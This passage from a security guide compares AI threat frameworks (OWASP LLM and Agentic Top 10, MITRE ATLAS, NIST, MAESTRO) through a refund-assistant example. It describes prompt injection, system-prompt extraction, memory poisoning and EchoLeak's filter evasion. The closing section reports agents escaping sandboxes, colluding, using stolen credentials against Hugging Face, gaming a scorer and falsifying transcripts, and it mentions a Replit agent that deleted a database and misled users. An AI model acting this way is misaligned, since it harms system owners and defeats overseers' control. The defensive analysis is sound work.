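OWASP based earlier editions on the judgement of practitioners, hundreds of whom voted on which risks mattered most. For the 2026 edition, it also collected records of 7,714 incidents. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs the project, told ReversingLabs that the records came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. The project built classifiers to sort the records and found that 6,639 of them (86%) had enough detail.

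The vote counted for 75% of the ranking and the incidents for 25%. The project leaders, quoted in Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10*, did not want "one noisy year of data" to overturn practitioners' judgement. They considered 25% enough to move an entry by a tier when the vote and the incidents differed sharply.

A calculation with invented scores shows how much the weights matter. Suppose prompt injection scores 9 out of 10 in the vote and 1 in the incident data, while misinformation scores 3 in the vote and 9 in the incident data.

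| Risk | Vote | Incidents | Score at 75% and 25% | Score at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 9 | 1 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Misinformation | 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 6.0 |

Prompt injection stays well ahead with OWASP's weights, but misinformation overtakes it with equal weights. The real scores will differ, but the real order must also depend on the weights, because OWASP acknowledges that prompt injection would not have made the top ten based on incidents alone.

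Expert judgement and the record agree on some risks. Infosecurity Magazine reports a close match for sensitive information disclosure. In the announcement by OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says the two agree most clearly on excessive agency. A team can be more confident in the high rank of these two risks than in that of prompt injection, which rests almost entirely on the vote.

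### The defence effect

OWASP attributes the low number of recorded prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect". Companies work hard to block injection, so few successful attacks reach a public database, and the count understates the risk. This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, the low count is no reason to relax those defenses.

However, there are at least three other possible explanations. Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in widely used products, so they would not normally include an attack on one shop's own assistant, and the shop might not notice the attack because the email looks like an ordinary complaint. The classifiers may also have filed some injections under their consequences. If a newspaper reported that a shop's chatbot had sent out a stranger's address, a classifier might reasonably label the story as sensitive information disclosure, even if hidden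 text had caused it. Finally, attackers may not have tried very often.

OWASP or other researchers could test these explanations in several ways:

- **Reread the records.** People could take a sample of the incidents filed under disclosure and excessive agency and look for how each one began. If many began with an injection, the classification explains part of the gap. This is probably the cheapest test, since OWASP already has the records.
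- **Count attempts.** Companies could report how many injections they block as well as how many succeed. The defence effect predicts many attempts and few successes. If there are few attempts, the low count owes more to attackers' lack of interest.
- **Set up decoys.** Researchers could run two sets of fake assistants, one with the usual defences and one without, and wait for attackers to find them. If the defences explain the low count, the undefended assistants should suffer many more successful attacks.
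- **Compare types of input.** Invicti describes instructions hidden in images, audio and video as mostly undefended. If defences are what keeps the numbers down, applications that accept these inputs should have more incidents for a given amount of use.

Sensitive information disclosure is hard to reconcile with OWASP's explanation. Companies also work hard to prevent leaks, yet leaks appear often in the incident record. OWASP could reply that leaks have many causes besides attacks, and that the law often requires companies to report them. But if reporting habits affect the counts that strongly, they might also explain the shortage of injection incidents.

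Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. This is compatible with a defence effect if the useful defences are outside the model. If those defences also fail to keep up, later editions should report more injection incidents.

If other companies' defences keep the count low, it should not reassure a shop without such defences. But if attackers rarely try, the shop could reasonably spend its money on something else first.

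### Why voters ranked misinformation low

Misinformation has the opposite pattern. Practitioners voted it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incidents, and OWASP moved it up from ninth place to seventh. Invicti thinks teams still judge misinformation by past LLM use, when a person usually read the answer and could question it. Now a program may act on the answer directly. In Invicti's example, a coding assistant reports a critical vulnerability that doesn't exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it.

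Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* suggests instead that security practitioners think mainly about attackers, although many failures don't involve one. This explanation seems more likely because it also accounts for the high vote for prompt injection. Both explanations come from companies that sell security products, and neither company reports having asked the voters. OWASP could ask them to rate the same wrong answer twice, once when a person reads it and once when a program acts on it. If Invicti is right, voters should rate misinformation much higher in the second case.

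Mend.io says the record shows that the most expensive failures are those without an attacker, but the incident ranking doesn't support this because it ranks failures by frequency rather than cost. A hundred wrong answers about its products may cost a shop less than one leak of its customer records.

The misinformation count may also be too high, because a customer who receives a wrong answer can see it and complain, and the complaint may end up in a database of AI harms. Prompt injection is harder to spot, since an attacker who uses hidden text tries not to be noticed. OWASP discounts the record for prompt injection but accepts it for misinformation. Both decisions may be right, but each needs its own reason. Advait Patel, who created the security tool OWASP DockSec, told ReversingLabs that the vote measures what practitioners worry about and the incidents measure what has caused harm. That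 is fair, but the incidents measure only the harm that somebody noticed and recorded.

### What the list omits

The list largely omits conventional flaws in the surrounding software, such as the forged email address, the raised refund limit and the incomplete logs found using STRIDE. This is reasonable for a list about LLMs, as long as the team also uses a method like STRIDE.

The list is also little help in working out the order of an attacker's steps, since its entries are numbered by importance. Suppose the system prompt tells the assistant to accept claims under £30 without a photograph. An attacker might first get the assistant to explain its rules, and then send a series of claims for £29. This attack starts with hidden context exposure, which is eighth on the list, and may never need an injection. OWASP recognises some of these connections. According to Invicti, the entry on hidden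 context treats exposure as an amplifier, because someone who knows the assistant's rules and tools can aim other attacks better. But a team that wants to recognise the attack from its early emails needs a description of the whole sequence.

The third limit, which OWASP sets itself, is that the LLM list covers models only as components of an application. Help Net Security quotes the project leaders as saying that once a model "becomes an actor", with tools, memory between sessions and downstream consequences, the separate OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications covers the risk.

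The refund assistant sits awkwardly on this boundary. Mend.io proposes three questions for deciding which list applies:

| Question | Answer for the refund assistant |
|---|---|
| Can it call tools or other systems? | Yes, the refund tool and the reply channel |
| Does it carry state between sessions? | No, because the code assembles a new prompt for each case |
| What can it write to, and what lies downstream? | It can cause payments and send emails, and customers may rely on both |

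The second answer could change if the shop saved the model's summary of each case as a support note. A later search might return that note, and one malicious email could then affect other customers' cases.

The boundary between the LLM and agentic lists is also less sharp than the project leaders suggest. Excessive agency is in the LLM list, but the worst harms it covers require a model with tools. Invicti reports that this entry refers readers to the agentic list, and that OWASP considers neither list complete on its own. The shop should therefore use both, even though its assistant has no memory. Working through the overlap takes a little time, but if the shop applied the boundary strictly, it might drop the LLM list when it added the refund tool and lose the entry on misinformation.

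### Common flaws and particular systems

In *Why PHANTOM-B?*, Shostack objects to relying solely on lists like OWASP's. He considers them excellent for awareness, but argues that a list of general vulnerabilities cannot show how a specific architecture will fail. He says teams should ask what can go wrong in their own system, and offers PHANTOM-B as a set of prompts for doing so in under an hour.

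The attack on order 48213 supports his point. A team using the OWASP entry on excessive agency would ask whether the refund tool has too much power. They would not learn from the entry that the tool's confirmation contains an address, or that the code copies the confirmation into the prompt. They would have to find that out from the diagram or the code.

But the same is true of STRIDE and PHANTOM-B, which were also written without knowledge of the refund assistant. They become specific when a team applies them to a description of its own system, and a team can do the same with OWASP's entries, as in the table above. Shostack's categories may well be better prompts, since eight short names are easier to remember than ten long ones of mixed kinds. That makes them more convenient, but it would take a trial with real teams to show that they help teams find more threats.

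OWASP's defenders can also reply that the list has a different purpose. Infosecurity Magazine describes it as a way to help developers and security professionals improve and prioritise their security strategies. A short ranked list is a good starting point for a company that has never considered prompt injection, and it can help a manager decide which training to pay for.

The reply is weaker when a team has to set priorities for one application, because OWASP's ranks are relative and averaged across the industry. Improper output handling came last in 2026 even though OWASP widened the entry. Patel says it fell because everything above it became more urgent, "not because output handling got safe". A shop whose assistant can include images and links in its replies should still check them. The shop might also rank misinformation above supply chain and poisoning, because it neither trains nor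 downloads a model, but its assistant tells customers every day what the shop will do for them.

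## Attacker techniques in MITRE ATLAS and NIST's attack taxonomy

Some attacks have several stages, as when the assistant's rules leak and £29 claims follow. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, records attacks as sequences in ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2, instead describes what an attacker wants, controls and knows.

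### How ATLAS is built

ATLAS groups attacks by tactic, which is the attacker's immediate goal. Discovery, for example, means learning about the target, and exfiltration means getting data out. Each tactic has techniques for reaching that goal, some of which have sub-techniques. Prompt injection is a technique, and its direct and indirect forms are sub-techniques. ATLAS also lists mitigations for the techniques and includes case studies, each of which describes one attack as a series of techniques.

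A technique can serve several goals. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) lists prompt injection under initial access, persistence, defence evasion and privilege escalation, and system prompt extraction under discovery and exfiltration. The customer with the £29 claims extracts the prompt for discovery, because the rules only help them plan the claims. A competitor who wanted to copy the shop's prompt would extract it for exfiltration.

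CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* describes one of the ATLAS case studies. In 2020, Microsoft's red team, whose job is to attack the company's own systems, targeted a model that allocated cloud resources. The team queried the model often enough to build a working copy, looked for inputs that the copy mishandled, and used them to make the real model approve resources it should have denied. An analyst using STRIDE could record the copying and the false approvals as two threats, but might not notice that one made the other possible. A defender who has read the case study and sees an unusual number of queries has reason to expect that the attacker will next try to fool the model.

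ATLAS has grown quickly. MITRE (2021) launched it with 30 techniques. In April 2025, Jedrzejewski and colleagues counted 58 techniques in 14 tactics, and only six of the techniques were specific to LLMs. MITRE worked with the security company Zenity to add techniques for agents in September 2025. AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), a copy of MITRE's data file, lists 16 tactics and 101 techniques for release 2026.05, which MITRE last modified on 27 May. EC-Council, a training company, also counts 35 mitigations and 57 case studies.

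Counts of the sub-techniques differ. Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, updated in August 2026, gives 77, which would bring the total of techniques and sub-techniques to 178, while EC-Council's total is 170. Both may have been right when written, since MITRE now releases updates monthly, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026). A team should record which release it used, so that readers can later tell whether the team overlooked a technique or MITRE had not yet added it.

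### Why ATT&CK is still necessary

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older and larger catalogue of how intruders operate in ordinary computer systems. The part of ATT&CK that covers company networks has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in version 20, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). ATLAS takes 14 of its 16 tactics from ATT&CK. The other two are AI model access, which covers how an attacker gets to query or obtain a model, and AI attack staging, which covers preparations such as building a copy of the model to practise on.

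Both of these are easy against the refund assistant. Anyone with an email address can reach the model. An attacker who finds out which hosted model the shop uses can probably rent it too and test emails on it. The shop's logs would show only the finished email, so the shop can't count on seeing failed attempts before a successful one.

An attack on an LLM application often begins as an ordinary intrusion. Suppose somebody wants to change the refund policy:

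1. They send a member of the support staff a link to a fake login page and obtain a password.
2. They log in as that person and find the document store.
3. They add a line to the policy that approves every claim for a lost parcel.
4. They write to the shop about a lost parcel. The orchestrating code retrieves the altered policy, the model follows it, and the refund tool pays.

ATT&CK covers the stolen password and the search through the shop's systems in detail, while ATLAS covers the altered document's effect on the model. A team that used only ATLAS might concentrate on filtering emails, but a filter would let this attack's email through because it contains no injection. With only ATT&CK, the team might protect the staff's passwords well but never consider what a changed sentence in a policy document can do.

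ATLAS includes some ordinary techniques, such as the use of valid accounts, and gives the ATT&CK identifiers for techniques it shares with ATT&CK. But the links are incomplete. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) examined 333 ATT&CK techniques, and ATLAS had explicit cross-references for only 33 of them. The researchers matched the others by tactic and labelled these matches as inferences.

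The catalogues also change at different times. MITRE split ATT&CK's defence evasion tactic in April 2026, but the ATLAS release of late May still has it as a single tactic. Version 20 of ATT&CK adds techniques that focus on AI, so the boundary between the catalogues is moving too.

### EchoLeak as a sequence of tactics

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes a flaw (CVE-2025-32711) that the research group Aim Labs found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on an organisation's emails and documents. An outsider could obtain confidential data through Copilot by sending an employee an email, even if the employee never clicked on anything. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft finished fixing it in May and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June.

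Two later papers, *EchoLeak* (2025) and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), supply the steps, which an analyst could sort into ATLAS tactics roughly as follows. The last column shows the corresponding steps in the attack on order 48213, in which a customer obtained a stranger's address.

| Tactic | EchoLeak | Order 48213 |
|---|---|---|
| Resource development | The attacker writes the email and sets up a server to receive data | The attacker writes the email |
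| Initial access | The email enters the material that Copilot can search | The email reaches the mail intake |
| Defence evasion | The email gets past Microsoft's filter for injections | Hidden text escapes the notice of anyone who glances at the email |
| Execution | Copilot retrieves the email and follows its instructions | The model follows the hidden text and requests a refund |
| Collection | Copilot retrieves internal data from outside the email | The refund tool's confirmation adds the stranger's address to the prompt |
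| Exfiltration | Copilot puts the data into a web request, which a trusted Microsoft service passes to the attacker's server | The reply channel emails the address to the attacker |

The order is approximate. EchoLeak involves defence evasion twice, because the attacker also has to get a link past a filter that removes links from Copilot's answers. The refund assistant makes exfiltration much easier, since it normally sends replies to whoever wrote in.

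Ravia calls the underlying problem an "LLM scope violation". TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes the researchers saying an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. According to the rule David C passes on, Copilot should have processed the email with the outsider's privileges, but it used the employee's.

The sequence does not show how serious the flaw was. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that Microsoft rated it 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, and Microsoft reported no known use of the flaw against customers.

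### What the sequence adds to a category

STRIDE would put EchoLeak under information disclosure, which is correct but leaves out the trusted service that carried the data out and the two filters that failed. Each row of the table above shows a point where a defender might stop the attack. Microsoft used filters to detect hostile text and suspicious links, but the researchers found wordings that the filters missed. A restriction at the collection step would have been harder to get round. If Copilot had been unable to combine an outsider's email with internal documents, the attacker would have had nothing worth sending out.

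Comparing several sequences can also reveal a step they share. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), part of MITRE, did this for incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous supervision. It mapped the incidents to ATLAS and identified "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on.

The shop can do the same on a small scale. The malicious email, the altered policy and the £29 claims all end with the refund tool paying, so the obvious control is a check in that tool that deals with all three. If the tool looks up the policy in the document store, it will approve payments under the altered policy, so it needs its own protected copy of the rules. The £29 claims comply with the rules, so stopping them would take a limit on how many claims each customer can make.

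A technique is also easier to test than a category. A tester checking for "indirect prompt injection" might send the assistant an email with instructions in it, whereas "elevation of privilege" gives little idea of what to try. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE's partners have written playbooks and code for simulating attacks, starting with prompt injection against organisations' chatbots.

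Even a technique may be too broad for designing tests, however. In *SoK: PIAtlas*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) collect over 440,000 attack instructions from 20 public datasets and propose six ways an injection can work on a model. For example, an attacker might disguise where the text comes from, supply a reason to comply, or make the instruction hard for a filter to read. They treat hiding text from human readers as a matter of delivery, separate from how the instruction is built. On that view, a tester who hides the same supervisor's approval in white text, tiny text and an attachment has tried three deliveries but only one kind of instruction. They also find that attackers in one public competition favoured methods that common benchmarks rarely include, so a good score on those benchmarks may be misleading.

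In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) point out that ATLAS supplies a vocabulary but no procedure for assessing a system, so they built one on top of it. An assessor scores each of a project's security controls from 0 to 3, using evidence such as configuration files and scan results. A program then uses the ATLAS mitigations to calculate how feasible each technique is, also from 0 to 3. ATLAS's mitigations are less specific than its techniques and too general for a program to check directly, so the researchers had to decide themselves which controls each mitigation required.

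They tried this on five open-source projects and then raised some of the control scores to the maximum. In KServe, a tool for running models on servers, the number of techniques with a feasibility of 0 rose from two to nine. That number could not have fallen, because the program's rules prevent a stronger control from making an attack more feasible. The more useful finding is that the worst risks did not fall, because they depended on controls the researchers had not changed.

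### NIST's description of the attacker

NIST AI 100-2 covers many of the same attacks as ATLAS but organises them differently. Its 2025 edition sorts attacks by the attacker's objective, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life cycle when the attack happens. Two attacks on the refund assistant compare as follows.

| | Malicious email | False policy added by an employee |
|---|---|---|
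| Objective | Integrity: make the assistant act against the shop's wishes | The same |
| Capability | Can add text to the prompt for one case | Can add text to the prompts for many cases |
| Knowledge | Has not seen the system prompt | Knows the refund rules and perhaps the system prompt |
| Stage | Deployment | Deployment |

The last row helps classify the false policy, which was awkward to place in OWASP's list because it could fall under poisoning. In NIST's taxonomy, poisoning happens during training or fine-tuning. The false policy changes what a finished model reads, so it is an indirect prompt injection, and retraining would not remove it.

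The row on knowledge is useful for checking defences. A shop might assume that customers do not know about the £30 limit for claims without a photograph and so will not exploit it. That defence fails as soon as one customer gets the assistant to reveal its instructions, or an employee mentions the limit to a friend.

NIST's remaining objectives for attacks on generative AI are to make a system unavailable, to obtain private information and to misuse a model for purposes its owner prohibits. A team that only calls a hosted model can divide the attacks according to who is able to prevent them:

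- **Indirect prompt injection** is largely the team's problem, because the team decides what text enters the prompt and what the output can trigger.
- **Direct attacks through the prompt** matter wherever users can write to the model. The provider can train it to resist them, but the team has to limit what happens when that fails.
- **Poisoning of the training data or the model** is mainly the provider's problem. The team can choose its provider carefully and repeat its tests whenever the model changes. If the shop fine-tuned the model on old customer emails, it would acquire a training stage of its own, and a customer could try to poison it.
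- **Extraction of private information** falls to both. The provider has to protect the training data, and the team has to protect the system prompt and the customer records that its code puts into the prompt.
- **Evasion**, in which an attacker alters an input so that a classifier mislabels it, belongs to NIST's part on predictive AI. A team that uses an LLM might skip that part, but a filter for prompt injections is often itself a classifier, and EchoLeak got past one.

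Shostack + Friends Blog describes ATLAS as more focused on those who call or operate an LLM than on those who train one. That makes it a better starting point than NIST's taxonomy for a team like the shop's, although the shop can also set aside some ATLAS techniques, such as publishing poisoned datasets. NIST's four properties are more useful afterwards, when the team judges who could carry out each attack.

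### What a catalogue of attacks leaves out

Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* that existing frameworks each cover only part of the problem. They rate ATLAS "yes" for AI security, "partial" for supply chains and the model's life cycle, and "no" for content safety, for multiple agents and tools, and for media other than text. They rate NIST's taxonomy mostly "partial" and note that NIST does not claim its terms are exhaustive. They rate Cisco's own framework, which the report introduces, "yes" in every category.

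The "no" for multiple agents and tools seems too harsh. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) records new techniques for agents in September 2025, three months before Cisco's report. Chang and colleagues may have had an earlier release in mind, or may have meant systems in which several agents work together. Either way, the "no" is now out of date for tools. Cunningham and Dotter describe more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from MITRE's latest phase of work with industry, which included an expansion on agents and LLMs.

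A more general worry is that a catalogue of known attacks must lag behind new ones. Aim Labs knew about EchoLeak for about five months before the public did, so no public catalogue could have included it during that time. However, MITRE describes ATLAS as drawing on red-team demonstrations and academic research as well as incidents. Since September 2025, MITRE has also labelled each technique by the strength of its evidence, and "feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.

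EchoLeak suggests that the lag matters more for details than for broad techniques. Jedrzejewski and colleagues' April 2025 list already included indirect prompt injection and data leakage from LLMs, two months before EchoLeak was disclosed. A team using ATLAS at that time could have foreseen that an email might make an assistant leak documents. It would have been much less likely to foresee that the documents would leave through a trusted Microsoft service, and would have had to examine its own system to find that out. Monthly releases shorten the delay only for teams that revisit their threat models.

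Cisco is right about harmful content. If hidden text makes the assistant insult a customer, ATLAS describes how the attacker got the instruction to the model, but it gives little help in deciding which replies are harmful. The omission is reasonable given MITRE's stated purpose, which is to raise awareness of threats to machine learning and present them in a form security researchers already know. It becomes a problem when a company uses only ATLAS and assumes somebody has considered what the assistant should never write.

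The assumption of an adversary is harder to work around because it affects how each entry describes a failure. Jedrzejewski and colleagues' list includes a technique called "Discover LLM Hallucination", in which an attacker looks for false statements that a model tends to make. The kettle reply would fit there if a customer kept asking about the return period until the assistant answered 60 days, and then held the shop to it. If an honest customer gets the same answer, a team has no attacker's steps to trace, but the shop may still have to accept a kettle back a month late.

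## Threat frameworks for AI agents

The refund assistant is a limited agent, with two tools, no memory between cases and no contact with other agents. If the shop gave it more tools, memory between cases or contact with other agents, each addition would bring a new threat.

### Four additions to the refund assistant

Suppose the shop gives its assistant one tool that changes a customer's delivery address and another that sends a replacement parcel. Someone who forges a customer's email address could then get the assistant to change the delivery address and send a replacement camera there. The new threat is a harmful sequence of permitted actions. Each tool's own checks would allow its step, so the shop needs a rule about the combination, such as sending no replacements to an address that changed in the past week. Infosecurity Magazine's *Turning the OWASP Agentic Top 10 into Operational AI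 Security*, an opinion piece, argues that the most damaging cases often involve an agent doing something it was technically allowed to do.

Next, the shop adds memory by saving the model's case summaries for later cases. A customer claims in an email that the shop always accepts late returns from loyalty-card holders, and the model records this as a fact in its summary. Weeks later, the assistant relies on that summary and accepts another customer's late return. This is memory poisoning, and it is hard to trace because the email that caused the mistake belongs to a different case. The shop could limit the damage by retrieving only summaries of the same customer's cases.

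The third addition is delegated identity. The assistant needs to use the courier's website, and the shop gives it a supervisor's login instead of its own account. Any customer who can influence the model may now get something done with the supervisor's authority, and the courier's records will show the supervisor's name. Longer chains of delegation make this worse. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Control the Chain, Secure the System* recommends that each agent in a chain have narrower permissions than the one before, but notes that this often fails in practice.

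Finally, the warehouse gets its own agent, which messages the assistant when a parcel comes back so that the assistant can refund the order. Anyone who can forge such a message can now get a refund. Authenticating the sender would stop forgeries, but the real warehouse agent could still send a false message if it misread a label.

### The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications

OWASP published a separate list for agents on 9 December 2025. OWASP (2025) describes it as a starting point for reducing the most critical risks of systems that plan and act, and says more than 100 experts helped develop it. The list introduces the principle of "least agency", which Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* explains as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks.

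The definitions below condense those in *Agentic Security* by Sotiropoulos (2026), the list's co-lead. The examples assume that the shop has made all four additions.

| Entry | Meaning | In the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Someone's text changes what the agent is working towards | The malicious email turns a complaint about one parcel into three refunds |
| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully | The assistant changes an address and sends a camera to it |
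| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with authority it inherited or should not have | A customer benefits from the supervisor's login |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Tools, prompts or agents that the system loads while running are malicious or altered | A courier's tool returns text that tells the assistant to send out customer records |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | The shop lets the assistant write scripts to calculate part refunds, and an email gets it to run a different script |
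| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | False content in memory or documents steers later behaviour | The invented rule about loyalty cards |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Agents accept messages that someone forged, altered or replayed | A forged message about a returned parcel |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | One fault spreads through connected agents | The warehouse agent marks a whole lorryload as returned, and the assistant refunds every order in it |
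| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | People approve something harmful because the agent's account of it is convincing | A supervisor approves a refund after reading a summary that wrongly describes the claim as checked |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | An agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | Under instructions to close cases quickly, the assistant stops asking for evidence and refunds every doubtful claim |

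Several entries can apply to one event, as in the LLM list. The malicious email hijacks the assistant's goal and causes it to misuse the refund tool. If a summary of the case preserves the false approval, the email also poisons the assistant's memory.

This list is broader than ATLAS because some of its entries need no attacker. Tech Jack Solutions' *Agent Threat Landscape* describes an agent that makes up a fact, uses a tool based on it, saves it to memory and passes it to other agents. The kettle reply could spread this way. If a summary recorded the return period as 60 days, the warehouse agent might start accepting late returns from everyone.

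The evidence for the entries is uneven. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, which announces the list, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) insist that the risks are not theoretical and name an incident for six of the ten. For example, they list EchoLeak under goal hijack, and a Replit coding agent that deleted a production database and then gave misleading replies about it under rogue agents. They name no incidents for identity abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures or misplaced human trust. Sotiropoulos illustrates these four with scenarios, such as a false alarm that makes a chain of defensive agents shut down a healthy network. The scenarios are plausible, but they give a team little idea of how often such things happen.

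### OWASP's longer list

The Top 10 grew out of an earlier list, OWASP's *Agentic AI: Threats and Mitigations* (2025), which originally had 15 threats. OWASP (2025) calls it a threat-model-based reference and the first in a series. OWASP revised the earlier list in December 2025 to match the Top 10.

A team looking for threats would do better with the original list of 15 than with the Top 10, which merges or drops some useful entries. *Agent Security*, a review of the original list, includes "Repudiation & Untraceability" and "Overwhelming Human in the Loop". The second would matter if the shop made its staff approve every refund over £100, because an attacker could send hundreds of plausible claims until staff approved them without reading. The nearest entry in the Top 10 is human-agent trust exploitation, but that concerns persuasive output, and tired staff might approve a badly written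 summary just as readily.

OWASP has a third list in its scoring system for agentic risks, which rates ten "core" risks. This list includes untraceability but has no separate entries for rogue agents or human trust. A team that records a threat as "OWASP agentic risk 9" therefore also needs to name the list.

All three lists depend on somebody turning their advice into controls. In September 2026, OWASP announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation, and described it as a step towards enforcing such controls while an agent runs.

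### MAESTRO's seven layers

MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome) divides an agentic system into seven layers in which a team should look for threats, whereas the OWASP lists name threats without dividing up the system. Ken Huang (2025) proposed MAESTRO for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*.

| Layer | In the refund assistant | One threat that Huang lists |
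|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The hosted model | A hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour |
| 2. Data operations | The document store, customer records and saved summaries | Malicious content in the retrieval process |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The software library through which the code calls the model and tools | Malicious code in the library |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The servers that run the code | An intruder moving from one server to others |
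| 5. Evaluation and observability | The logs and the tests | Sensitive data exposed through logs |
| 6. Security and compliance | A filter for prompt injection, if it uses a model | An attacker evading the filter |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The refund tool, the courier's website and the warehouse agent | Someone impersonating an agent |

The sixth layer cuts across the others, since every part of the system needs some protection.

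Huang sets out six steps. The team assigns the parts of its system to the layers, looks for threats within each layer, looks for threats that cross layers, rates the threats by likelihood and impact, plans mitigations, and then carries them out and monitors the system. He lists about 50 threats within layers and five patterns of threats across them, including privilege escalation and the spread of a corrupted goal from one agent to others. In his example, an attacker breaks into a container that runs an agent (layer 4) and plants malicious data in the agent's data store (layer 2), which corrupts the model at its next update (layer 1). The shop does not train its model, so the attack would stop at the second step there, although the planted data could still change the refunds.

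Huang argues that STRIDE lacks the scope for threats such as data poisoning and does not explicitly cover interactions between agents. The point about agents is fair, but the one about poisoning is weaker, because Moia and colleagues had no trouble treating poisoned data as tampering. Huang's own lists also repeat STRIDE's categories across MAESTRO's layers, with denial of service appearing in four of the seven. Much of what MAESTRO adds is therefore a list of places to look for threats, along with model attacks that matter mostly to companies that train models.

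OWASP's April 2025 guide to threat modelling for multi-agent systems uses MAESTRO in this way. *Reference for Repeatable Agentic AI Threat Modeling*, a playbook based on the guide, explains that MAESTRO complements OWASP's list of agentic threats, with the layers used to locate the listed threats in a system. According to CISO Insights' *The MAESTRO Framework*, the guide also considers four factors that make threats worse across layers: unpredictable behaviour, autonomy, the management of agents' identities, and communication between agents. For memory poisoning, the shop might start with the summaries in layer 2, then ask whether the logs in layer 5 would show which email was responsible, and whether the warehouse agent in layer 7 reads the same summaries.

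In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance released *MAESTRO v2* (2026) for open peer review, with ten layers in three domains, up from seven layers. Teams do not yet use the method routinely. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, call it an excellent conceptual map but complain that companies are putting agents into production without threat models. Researchers have tried it on prototypes. For instance, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, built a network-monitoring agent and used the original seven layers to look for the agent's vulnerabilities.

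### Layers and diagram elements

STRIDE-per-element divides a system by what each part does with data, while MAESTRO divides it by the kind of technology. Drawing an agent for STRIDE-per-element takes more care than drawing an ordinary program, but a team can, for example, draw the agent's memory as a separate data store. Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride* therefore overstates the problem when it argues that STRIDE-per-element's division fails for agents because an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once.

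Layers make shared components easier to see. Suppose the refund assistant and the warehouse agent use the same software library. The data-flow diagram shows them as two processes, perhaps with a trust boundary between them, but omits the library because it is neither a process nor a data store. An attacker who adds malicious code to the library's next update compromises both agents without crossing the boundary. A team that works through layer 3 has to list the libraries and will probably notice that the agents share one.

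Diagram elements are better for seeing how data moves between customers. The invented rule about loyalty cards starts in one customer's email, passes into a summary and comes out in another customer's case. In MAESTRO, the summaries, support notes and customer records all belong to layer 2, so a team could finish that layer with only a general note about poisoned data. The diagram has one arrow from a customer's case into a store and another from the store into every other customer's case. An analyst who sees both arrows is likely to ask who may write to the store and who reads from it. Bishop Fox concludes that teams will end up using both frameworks, and these two cases support that.

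### The July 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although no person had told them to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. It ran the agents in sandboxes meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. OpenAI published a technical report in August. On the same day, two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

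Some of the test tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents that received them looked for other ways to get a passing score, and found that they could leave each other notes in a software repository that OpenAI had provided for installing packages. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there. Agents reached the internet through an unknown flaw in the repository, found exposed login credentials, and used them along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to get into parts of its production infrastructure. About 700 agents took part. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

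The finer details are less certain than this outline because Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and their data lacked a small part of the activity.

Had analysts applied each framework to the main events, they would probably have classified them as follows.

| Event | STRIDE | ATLAS | Agentic Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents leave notes for each other in the repository | Tampering with a data store | No obvious tactic | Rogue agents, which covers collusion |
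| Agents get past the sandbox's controls | Elevation of privilege | Privilege escalation | Tool misuse and exploitation |
| Agents use other people's credentials | Spoofing | Initial access | Identity and privilege abuse |
| Agents obtain internal data and private code | Information disclosure | Collection, exfiltration | Only as a result of other entries |
| Agents falsify parts of their own transcripts | Tampering, repudiation | Defence evasion | Rogue agents |
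| Agents seek a passing score by forbidden means | No category | No tactic | Rogue agents |

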